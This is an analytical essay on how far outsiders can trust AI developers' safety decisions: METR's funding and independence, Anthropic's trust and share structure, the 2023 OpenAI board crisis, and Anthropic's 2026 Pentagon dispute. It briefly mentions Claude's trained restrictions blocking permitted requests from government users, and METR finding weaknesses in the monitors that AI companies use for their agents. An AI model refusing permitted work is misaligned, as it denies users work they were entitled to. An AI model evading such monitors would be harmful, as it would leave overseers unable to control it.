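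METR says that it is funded by donations, that it discloses conflicts of interest it cannot remove, and that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It was previously open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding, according to a fundraising post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR no longer looks dependent on any single $10 million grant.

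METR still depends on the companies' goodwill. It admitted that the need for good working relationships had affected its pilot assessment of the four companies. It had resisted redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

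METR has nevertheless published unwelcome results. Its researchers found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. METR also judged, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

If METR does lean towards the companies, its criticism deserves more weight and its approval less. Suppose an observer gives a developer's claim a 0.3 probability of being true. An independent evaluator endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, while a friendly evaluator endorses 98% of true claims and 70% of false ones. An endorsement from the independent evaluator raises the observer's probability to 0.79, but one from the friendly evaluator raises it only to 0.38. A rejection by the friendly evaluator lowers it to 0.03, slightly below the 0.05 after a rejection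 by the independent one.

People who suspect that AI companies exaggerate danger have a different reason to discount METR's judgment. Its mission is to warn the world about losing control of AI, and many of its donors presumably support it because they fear that too. When a developer announces a halt and METR agrees that the danger was real, this bias may matter more than METR's friendships.

Cotra answers that evaluators should publish enough evidence for other scientists to judge their work, so that it would not matter much who the evaluators' friends were. The November redactions show that METR is far from being able to do this. METR has also avoided claiming too much authority in the past. In an earlier statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight.

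### Decision-makers who own no shares

Even with the best evaluator, the developer still makes the decision, and its leaders usually own part of the company. Suppose a halt would reduce the value of a $1 trillion company by 2%. Unlike a director with no shares, one with 0.01% of the shares would lose $2 million and so has a reason to find the evidence of danger unconvincing.

If directors without shares vote to carry on, observers can be more confident that greed did not motivate them. Their vote to halt is harder to interpret, because they lose almost nothing by it. A small private benefit, such as influence over the company or the admiration of people who fear AI, could be enough to make an indifferent director vote to halt.

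People who own no shares in a company can still want power over it. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but he still cared who ran it. A vote to halt is more persuasive when the directors could lose something else by it, such as their seats or their reputations.

Companies often settle for disclosing conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested the effect of disclosure by asking people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure may work better with regulators or journalists, who can check the advice against other sources.

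Recusal goes further by removing the person with the conflict from the decision. A board can use it when one of nine directors owns shares in a supplier, but not when all nine own shares in the company, because nobody would be left to vote.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without shares, the power to choose most of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, the trustees are meant to be independent and financially disinterested. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes how the company separated voting power from financial stake.

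| Class | Who holds it | What it controls | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Election of a majority of the board | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the other directors | None |
| A | Public investors and the founders | The remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |
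| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The structure protects a costly halt from impatient investors, because public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or replace the trust's directors. It also protects the founders if they make a bad decision. An outsider can't tell from the share classes alone which purpose mattered more to the founders.

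The founders have both money and power at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4% of the company. At a valuation of $2 trillion, that stake would be worth about $28 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but would still keep nearly $6 billion. Giving shares away does not reduce a founder's say over the F share. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public vote. The F share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days.

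The trust has less power than its majority on the board suggests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule it. The trustees also have only indirect influence over whether to halt a model, because they choose the directors who oversee the executives who decide. The filing's opening description of financially disinterested people applies to the trustees but not to those directors. Changing the board may take too long when a company must decide about a dangerous model overnight, as OpenAI did with Astra.

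The trustees have interests of their own, even without shares. One of them, Richard Fontaine, runs CNAS, the think tank that proposed the government-run rating for jailbreaks. Anyone using CNAS's work to judge Anthropic should know about this connection, although the proposal doesn't look like a favour to the company, since it would have given the government more power over it.

People without votes can still have influence. For example, Amazon's shares in Anthropic give it almost no say in the company's affairs, yet the June order followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury secretary.

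### Independence needs public standing

Under the rules Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees elect their own successors. This keeps investors from choosing them, but no voter or public official chooses them either. If the trust ever used its power to stop a popular product, customers and employees would ask who the trustees were and why they should have that power.

Legal authority may not help an independent body much if too few people support its decision. OpenAI's non-profit board had the right to remove Altman in 2023, but employees and investors could make the company unworkable without him. An independent body needs people who will support an unpopular decision, or at least wait to hear the reasons for it, and it cannot easily win that support during a crisis.

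Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Trustees like these may give the trust public credibility that AI safety specialists would not, though specialists might be better at recognising a dangerous model.

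The trust could build its standing by following the example of the Federal Reserve, which Bernanke used to chair. The Fed chair regularly testifies before Congress, and the committee that sets interest rates publishes its votes and minutes. Anthropic's trustees could likewise explain each important decision in public, including decisions not to intervene. Observers would then have a record to judge the trustees by before they ordered anything dramatic.

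### Other witnesses

People outside these formal arrangements can also support a developer's account. How much their support counts depends on what they know and what they would lose by lying. The ranking below is based on how well they can show why a developer halted. Government testers would come first if it were based on how well they can show that the danger was real.

| Rank | Witness | What the testimony can establish | What it cannot establish |
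|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employee who saw the decision and speaks at personal cost | What managers knew and discussed, and that the employee believes the account | That the danger was real, or that the employee saw all the reasons |
| 2 | A rival that confirms the claim against its own interest | That experts with similar models take the danger seriously | What the developer's managers were thinking |
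| 3 | A business partner whose testimony endangers its own investment | That a well-informed partner considers the problem serious | That the partner has no other motive |
| 4 | Government testers | What the model could do under the test conditions | Why the developer halted |

Employees are the first witnesses to consider because few others can know what managers discussed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said about the company, but he could still have been wrong. Employees risk less when they speak anonymously or sign a letter with many colleagues, as they did in July 2026. An employee who supports the company's account and keeps valuable shares is a much weaker witness, even if they know just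 as much.

Rival AI companies have the expertise to judge a danger but rarely have a reason to help each other. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. OpenAI reported that Claude did slightly better than OpenAI's own o3 model at following higher-ranking instructions when a user contradicted them. This was credible because OpenAI gained nothing by praising a competitor. When both companies warn that AI in general is dangerous, their agreement is weaker evidence, since both might benefit from the same slowdown.

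Government testers can check dangers that other outsiders can't, as the UK institute did with Mythos. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits them with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and the methods attackers are likely to use. But when the government orders a halt, its testers are no longer outsiders. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, reportedly praised Fable 5's safeguards, and that praise counts for more than CAISI's support for the order against the model would have.

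Witnesses who agree are most persuasive when they have different reasons to lie. If an employee who will lose money, a competitor and a foreign government's testers all support the same account, it is hard to think of a shared motive to lie. Three evaluators with the same donors and friends would add much less to one another's testimony.

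## Removing a leader: the OpenAI board in 2023

Three of the four directors who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 owned no shares in the company and made no money from his removal, yet many people called it a coup. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board. In May 2026, most of the people involved testified before a California jury in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Their testimony shows much of what the directors knew and why almost nobody inside the company defended them.

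### Whether the removal was a precaution

The vote against Altman did not block any AI activity, since OpenAI went on training models and selling ChatGPT. The removal might still count as a precaution if, as many people assumed, the directors wanted a new leader who would slow the company down. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a philanthropic movement whose members often worry about AI.

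The directors denied this early on. When Helen Toner left the board, she wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". In December 2023 she told the *Wall Street Journal* that the reason was a lack of trust, not AI safety. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI afterward, also wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, supplied many of the complaints against Altman. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*).

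In May 2024, however, Toner said on a podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. PYMNTS (2024) reported that Bret Taylor, the new chair, responded by citing WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the reason for Altman's removal.

Toner and Taylor contradict each other less than they seem to. A director can object to receiving false information about safety checks without believing that any particular product is dangerous. One disputed incident involved GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and the company's deployment safety board, which reviewed new models. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that she was wrongly told the legal department had cleared a model to skip this review. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance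 hired by Musk's lawyers, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts.

The directors would probably have removed Altman even without any concern about safety. Apart from the inaccurate safety information, they also believed that he had hidden other important facts, lied to directors about a colleague and set his executives against one another. Concern about safety does help explain why they cared so much about his honesty. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that she had growing doubts about the board's oversight at a time when the stakes were "going to get a lot higher". But the removal was mainly a decision about trust and control, and outsiders mistook it for a precaution.

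In 2024, Toner and McCauley gave safety more weight as a reason for the removal, but they were also arguing then that AI companies could not regulate themselves. The earlier denials that safety was the reason are better evidence, because safety would have been a more flattering explanation than a quarrel over management.

The WilmerHale review supports the same conclusion, though critics had reason to distrust it. Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, chose the firm. It interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a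 neutral witness either. The summary did say that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, a finding that favoured the old board and that the new board had little to gain by inventing.

### The complaints and the memo

Murati had complained to Altman directly more than a year before his removal. In a document from September 2022, she wrote that constant panic about projects and people "generates chaos and churn". She also described his view that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue, no matter how.

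Two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling the board in advance. Toner learned about it from screenshots on Twitter. Zilis, then a director, testified that the entire board had expressed "extreme concern". The launch was modest and few people expected ChatGPT to become so popular, so the omission looks worse in hindsight than it probably did to Altman.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been considering removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. According to the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors left in 2023, which made a majority against Altman possible. A director who raised the matter without enough votes would have exposed himself and changed nothing, so Sutskever had a reason to wait, even though waiting looks like plotting.

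In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever took his concerns to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora. They asked him for supporting screenshots, and he wrote a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and board chair.

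Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and some of the accusations were hearsay. For example, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, later said that it had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI.

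In the memo, Sutskever also suggested people the board might talk to, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had followed up. He had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described because, he said, "it didn't occur to me." He admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He said the case had taught him how important first-hand knowledge is.

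The directors relied only partly on the memo, because they had dealt with Altman for years and had seen some of the conduct themselves. Toner testified that the complaints from Sutskever and Murati had added substantially to concerns the board already had. She said there was "no one single cause" (Newsday, 2026). Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

Most of these witnesses had something to protect. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Murati now runs a competing AI company. Sutskever estimated his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. His testimony about Altman's dishonesty is more credible because he had reason to protect OpenAI. His complaint that the board was inexperienced and rushed the process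 did not conflict with that interest, but WilmerHale also found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. The board announced this the next day. In its statement (OpenAI, 2023), it referred to a "deliberative review process" and said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman lost his position as chair and resigned from the company within hours.

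Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reply was defensible as a point about the non-profit's purpose, because the directors owed their duty to humanity and not to the company. But the employees' jobs and savings depended on the company, so her reply gave them a reason to fear the board.

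By Sunday investors were pressing for Altman's return. The board said in a second statement that his "behavior and lack of transparency" had prevented it from supervising the company properly. This statement gave slightly more detail than the first but still described no incident that anyone could check. Murati told Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, that she was not putting her name to it. That night the board replaced her with Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

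Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Nadella offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. The offer made the employees' threat to leave much more credible, because they could continue similar work under the same leaders.

On Monday more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and the number eventually passed 750. The signers included Murati, whose name came first, and Sutskever, the two people whose evidence had persuaded the board to act. Sutskever later said he regretted his role in the removal, Newsday reported.

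Toner said that an OpenAI lawyer also told her she would be breaching her legal duties if she did not resign immediately. By Wednesday 22 November, OpenAI had announced Altman's return. In messages that OpenAI published, he listed the new board members as Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with a non-voting observer from Microsoft. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, after the WilmerHale review, so the directors who removed him won some concessions.

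### Reasons without examples

The board's silence, more than anything else, made the removal look like a seizure of power. The directors had mentioned a review, which implied that they had evidence, so publishing none looked more suspicious. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and four directors who would not say what he had done, three of whom they rarely saw.

One defence of the silence is that details would have exposed informants. Altman could have recognised many of the screenshots as Murati's, and one of them showed messages between him and Brockman. But the directors also had examples that would have exposed nobody, because they had experienced the incidents themselves. On Friday afternoon they could have published something like this:

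> Mr Altman launched ChatGPT without telling the board. He did not tell us that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. On several occasions he gave us inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. An outside firm will review these matters, and we will publish its findings by 31 January.

Toner made the first three claims publicly six months later. Some employees would have considered them minor, and Altman would have offered innocent explanations. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Toner saying he always could. But employees could have argued about whether these reasons justified removing him instead of imagining worse ones. The claim about safety processes would have needed at least one documented instance, because it was the hardest for outsiders to check and the most damaging to Altman.

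Another defence is that Altman might have sued over a more detailed statement. That is a good reason to avoid the word "lied", which requires proof of what someone knew, but a weaker reason to withhold dates and events that the board could document. The directors' lawyers may have advised them to say as little as possible, but that advice would have addressed only the risk of a lawsuit, and the directors faced losing the whole company.

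The directors also feared that any warning would let Altman organise against them. That justified secrecy before the vote, especially if they believed he had already tried to manipulate the board's membership. That reason no longer applied once they had dismissed him. They had been discussing his removal for weeks, so they could have written the explanation in advance.

### An interim leader who would not defend the decision

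The board chose Murati because she knew the company and already led its research, product and safety teams. She was also a main source of the complaints, so employees would have had good reason to take them seriously if they heard them from her. But Toner testified that Murati was "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced the board. Murati wanted the board to legitimise the decision before she would go on serving. Toner thought that Murati herself had "a pivotal role to play" in doing that and didn't realise it.

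Murati, however, testified that Altman had sometimes been deceptive but that she wanted him to remain chief executive, and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She thought the board had not followed a process that people could trust, and by the weekend she feared that the company would collapse.

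But her account is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's. He testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). By early Monday she had also told Altman in a message that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". A few hours later she told a Microsoft executive that the board was close to resigning.

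Before they voted, the directors could have asked her for the two commitments they needed, which were to serve for several months and to tell employees that she had raised concerns herself. She already knew about the complaints, so asking would have added little risk of a leak. If she had refused, they would have known that they had neither a successor nor a public witness, and could have waited. An outside candidate would have been harder to recruit secretly, although the board persuaded Shear to take the job within a weekend, when its position was much worse.

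### Toner's paper and her seat

Altman objected to Toner's CSET paper, which had praised Anthropic's restraint. Toner says that he then "started lying to other board members" to get her removed, when board members were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. A critic could say that she voted to dismiss Altman while he was trying to force her off the board.

Altman had a reasonable complaint about the paper. A director who publicly praises a competitor can embarrass the company she oversees, and Sutskever testified that he had found it "not far from obviously inappropriate". Sutskever had even supported Toner's removal at one point, so he was unlikely to have voted against Altman to protect her seat, and the dispute is a poor explanation of the vote as a whole. If Altman did lie to directors about a colleague, that was a legitimate reason to dismiss him, because a board cannot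 supervise an executive who uses deception to choose its members.

Normally a director who has a personal dispute with the CEO should leave the decision to remove him to others. But OpenAI's board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, so the four votes against Altman were a bare majority, and Toner's abstention would probably have saved him. The board could have avoided depending on her vote by filling its empty seats earlier, though Altman would have had a say in who filled them. Otherwise, the directors could have disclosed Toner's dispute with Altman in their first statement. Critics would have used it against them, but could not have said the board hid it.

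### The talks with Anthropic

The dispute over the paper looked worse because the board then talked to Anthropic about a merger. Sutskever testified that this happened on the Saturday or Sunday after the removal. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made contact first, but he remembered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He joined a call with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He also recalled that the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

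In a response quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied arranging the call and said Sutskever was wrong to remember the other directors as supportive. Press reports in November 2023 gave a third version, in which the board approached Amodei about both becoming OpenAI's CEO and a merger, and he declined both. All three versions include contact between the board and Anthropic, but they differ on who wanted what.

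Nothing in the testimony shows that anyone planned a merger before the vote, and the complaints against Altman were much older than the merger talks, so the talks are weak evidence of why the directors removed him. But people were already asking who would gain from the removal, and few things could have raised more suspicion than talks about giving a direct competitor control of OpenAI.

The directors had some reason to discuss a merger. OpenAI was in danger of losing its staff, and its charter commits it to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. That clause did not describe the situation in November 2023, but it shows that the non-profit's founders had considered putting the mission ahead of the company's independence. Even so, the directors could have refused to discuss a merger until a permanent chief executive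 was in place. The talks were brief and led nowhere, so they would have lost little by refusing.

### A procedure for removing a leader

The OpenAI board's mistakes in 2023 suggest six steps for a board that wants people to believe its reasons for removing a leader. The steps apply equally when the reason is a dangerous model.

| Step | What it requires | What OpenAI's board did | Would doing it fully have kept Altman out? |
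|---|---|---|---|
| Dated record | For each incident, the date, a first-hand witness and any explanation the leader gave | Relied partly on a memo with much second-hand material | Probably not, since few employees would have read it in time |
| Disinterested deciders | No shares in the company and no personal dispute with the leader | Three of the four had no shares, but Toner's seat was in dispute | Probably not |
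| Named witnesses | At least two people who agree before the vote to speak publicly | Had none, and both main informants later signed the staff letter | Possibly |
| Reasons within hours | Several examples that outsiders can check, and a date for a full account | Published one general phrase, then another two days later | Possibly, if the witnesses had confirmed them |
| Successor | Someone who has agreed to serve and to defend the decision | Appointed Murati, then Shear two days later | Possibly |
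| No gain for the voters | A promise not to take the leader's job or negotiate with competitors, and to leave the board by a set date | Took no money, but kept control and talked to Anthropic | Probably not, though the charge of a coup would have been weaker |

The last step would have most directly answered the accusation that the directors wanted power. The four could have announced on Friday that they would all resign within 90 days, after appointing new directors with no ties to Altman or any competitor. Directors who wanted control of OpenAI would not have made that promise. Three of the four lost their seats the following week anyway and got no credit for giving them up.

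In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, Mowshowitz thinks the removal would have succeeded if those involved had been open about their reasons from the start and had otherwise carried it out well. He particularly blames Murati's refusal to support the board. This is plausible, because employees decide whether to threaten to leave partly by watching what respected colleagues do. A letter that began with Murati's signature was much safer to sign than one she had publicly opposed would have been.

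Employees' financial interests make it less certain that a better explanation would have changed the outcome. In November 2023 OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and many stood to become rich within weeks. The removal threatened that sale whether or not Altman had lied. Even if a good explanation had persuaded a quarter of the 750 who signed the letter, the remaining 560 or so would have been nearly three-quarters of the staff, still enough to cripple the company. A detailed record, impartial directors and a promise to resign would have answered doubts about the board's motives, but employees would still have expected to lose money.

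A board could reduce this problem by having the successor promise on the first day that the employees' share sale would go ahead, if the investors agreed. Waiting until after the sale would also reduce it, but the buyers would have bought the shares without knowing that the directors were about to dismiss the chief executive, which would be unfair to them and possibly illegal.

Instead of dismissing Altman, the directors could also have put him on paid leave for two weeks, cut off his access to company systems and hired an outside firm to hear his side. This would have addressed their fear of warning him and given him a chance to respond, which WilmerHale found he never had. Employees might still have rebelled, but destroying a company is harder to justify over a two-week absence than over a permanent one. A suspension would also have given the sale's investors less reason to withdraw immediately.

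A board that expects to need witnesses one day should remove clauses that penalise former employees for speaking out, and do so long before any dispute, while it still has the leader's cooperation. Under OpenAI's exit agreements in November 2023, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman later said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back and that he had not known about the provision. But former employees who shared the board's concerns still had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

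## Refusing a customer: Anthropic and the Pentagon

OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, so people mostly argued about their reasons. A company that refuses a customer can have excellent reasons and still overstep, because it denies a use to someone who may claim the right to decide, whereas a developer that halts gives up an activity of its own. If a water company cut off a hospital because it disapproved of one of the hospital's treatments, few people would care how sincere the company was.

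Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, raised this problem on a large scale. The lawsuits that followed made public much of what the two sides had said to each other.

### What Anthropic refused and what it accepted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the contract history, most of it undisputed. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military users was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting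 and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January, Hegseth extended the demand to other suppliers. Defense One (2026) reported that his new AI strategy required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract within 180 days.

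*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February, explained which uses Anthropic supported and which it refused.

| Use | Anthropic's position | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence | Supported | They help to defend democracies |
| Operational planning, simulation and cyber operations | Supported, and already under way | The same |
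| Partially autonomous weapons | Supported | They are vital to defence, as in Ukraine |
| Fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved | Refused for now, with an offer of joint research | Today's models are too unreliable, and proper oversight does not exist |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Refused | It is incompatible with democratic values, even where the law allows it |

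In the comments on a forum post by Peacock (2026), *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*, a reader from outside the United States pointed out that the surveillance limit protected only Americans. Another reader noted that Anthropic had no objection in principle to autonomous weapons.

### From negotiation to blacklist

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without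 the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because they treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

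Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the justification afterwards. In a four-page memo dated Monday 2 March, he said that the company wanted an "operational veto" and had become an unacceptable security threat. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

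### Two statutes and two rulings

Lawfare explained that Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had used two supply-chain statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute at issue, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system.

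Lin thought the security explanation was a pretext. Michael wrote his memo after Hegseth had announced the result, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. The explanation also changed. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later he no longer made that claim, and the government's lawyers eventually relied on the risk that Anthropic would "poison" a future version of the model.

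A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". In April it had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

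Katsas relied partly on incidents in which restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude sometimes blocked requests from government users, and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. Lin had considered similar evidence and given it little weight. The blocked requests she examined came from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

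The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. It did not revive Trump's order to the other agencies or Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, which the government admitted had no basis in the statute. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

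### Why sincerity was not the main dispute

Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of sincerity than most halts. Hegseth told Amodei the penalty two days before Amodei refused, and a company indifferent to the two uses could have avoided it by signing. Anthropic later estimated that the full penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The refusal also brought benefits. One commenter on Peacock's post thought it might be good strategy because Anthropic gained attention and downloads from its conflicts with the Pentagon. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing that spring, but by then Lin had suspended many of the penalties, which Amodei could not have counted on in February.

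Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of "duplicity" three days after privately calling its concerns understandable. But the Pentagon's case was mainly about who was entitled to decide, and the appeals court upheld the exclusion without finding that Anthropic had lied about its reasons.

### The government's argument

The government argued that elected officials answer for military decisions, that existing law sets the limits on those decisions, and that a supplier who adds further limits holds a veto.

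Both sides agreed that officials should make military decisions. According to MeriTalk, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Amodei agreed that private companies do not make military decisions. But the right to make those decisions is different from a right to buy tools from a particular company. Officials can still carry out their decisions if they can buy a similar product elsewhere, and Hegseth said they could.

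The argument is stronger against a supplier that the military cannot quickly replace. Anthropic was closer to being such a supplier than Hegseth implied, since the military was already using Claude for intelligence analysis and planning, and he allowed six months to replace it. Congress passed the Defense Production Act to compel companies to supply things the country needs. Hegseth threatened to use that law but instead chose a designation meant for saboteurs. Using the Act would at least have tested in court whether its powers extend this far.

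The claim that existing law should set the limits is appealing because voters can remove legislators but not Amodei. He answered that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could cheaply combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Legislators who allowed the purchases may never have considered this use of the records.

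Amodei's example shows that the law has a gap, but not that a company should fill it. One supplier's contract binds only those who use its product, so Anthropic was not making law for the country. But if every leading developer adopted the same term, the military might be unable to do something Congress had allowed, and the companies would have come close to making law.

If the Pentagon had no interest in either use, as it said, Anthropic's limits would have constrained the military very little, and the refusal prevented very little harm. In that case, both sides were taking large risks over who could set the limits.

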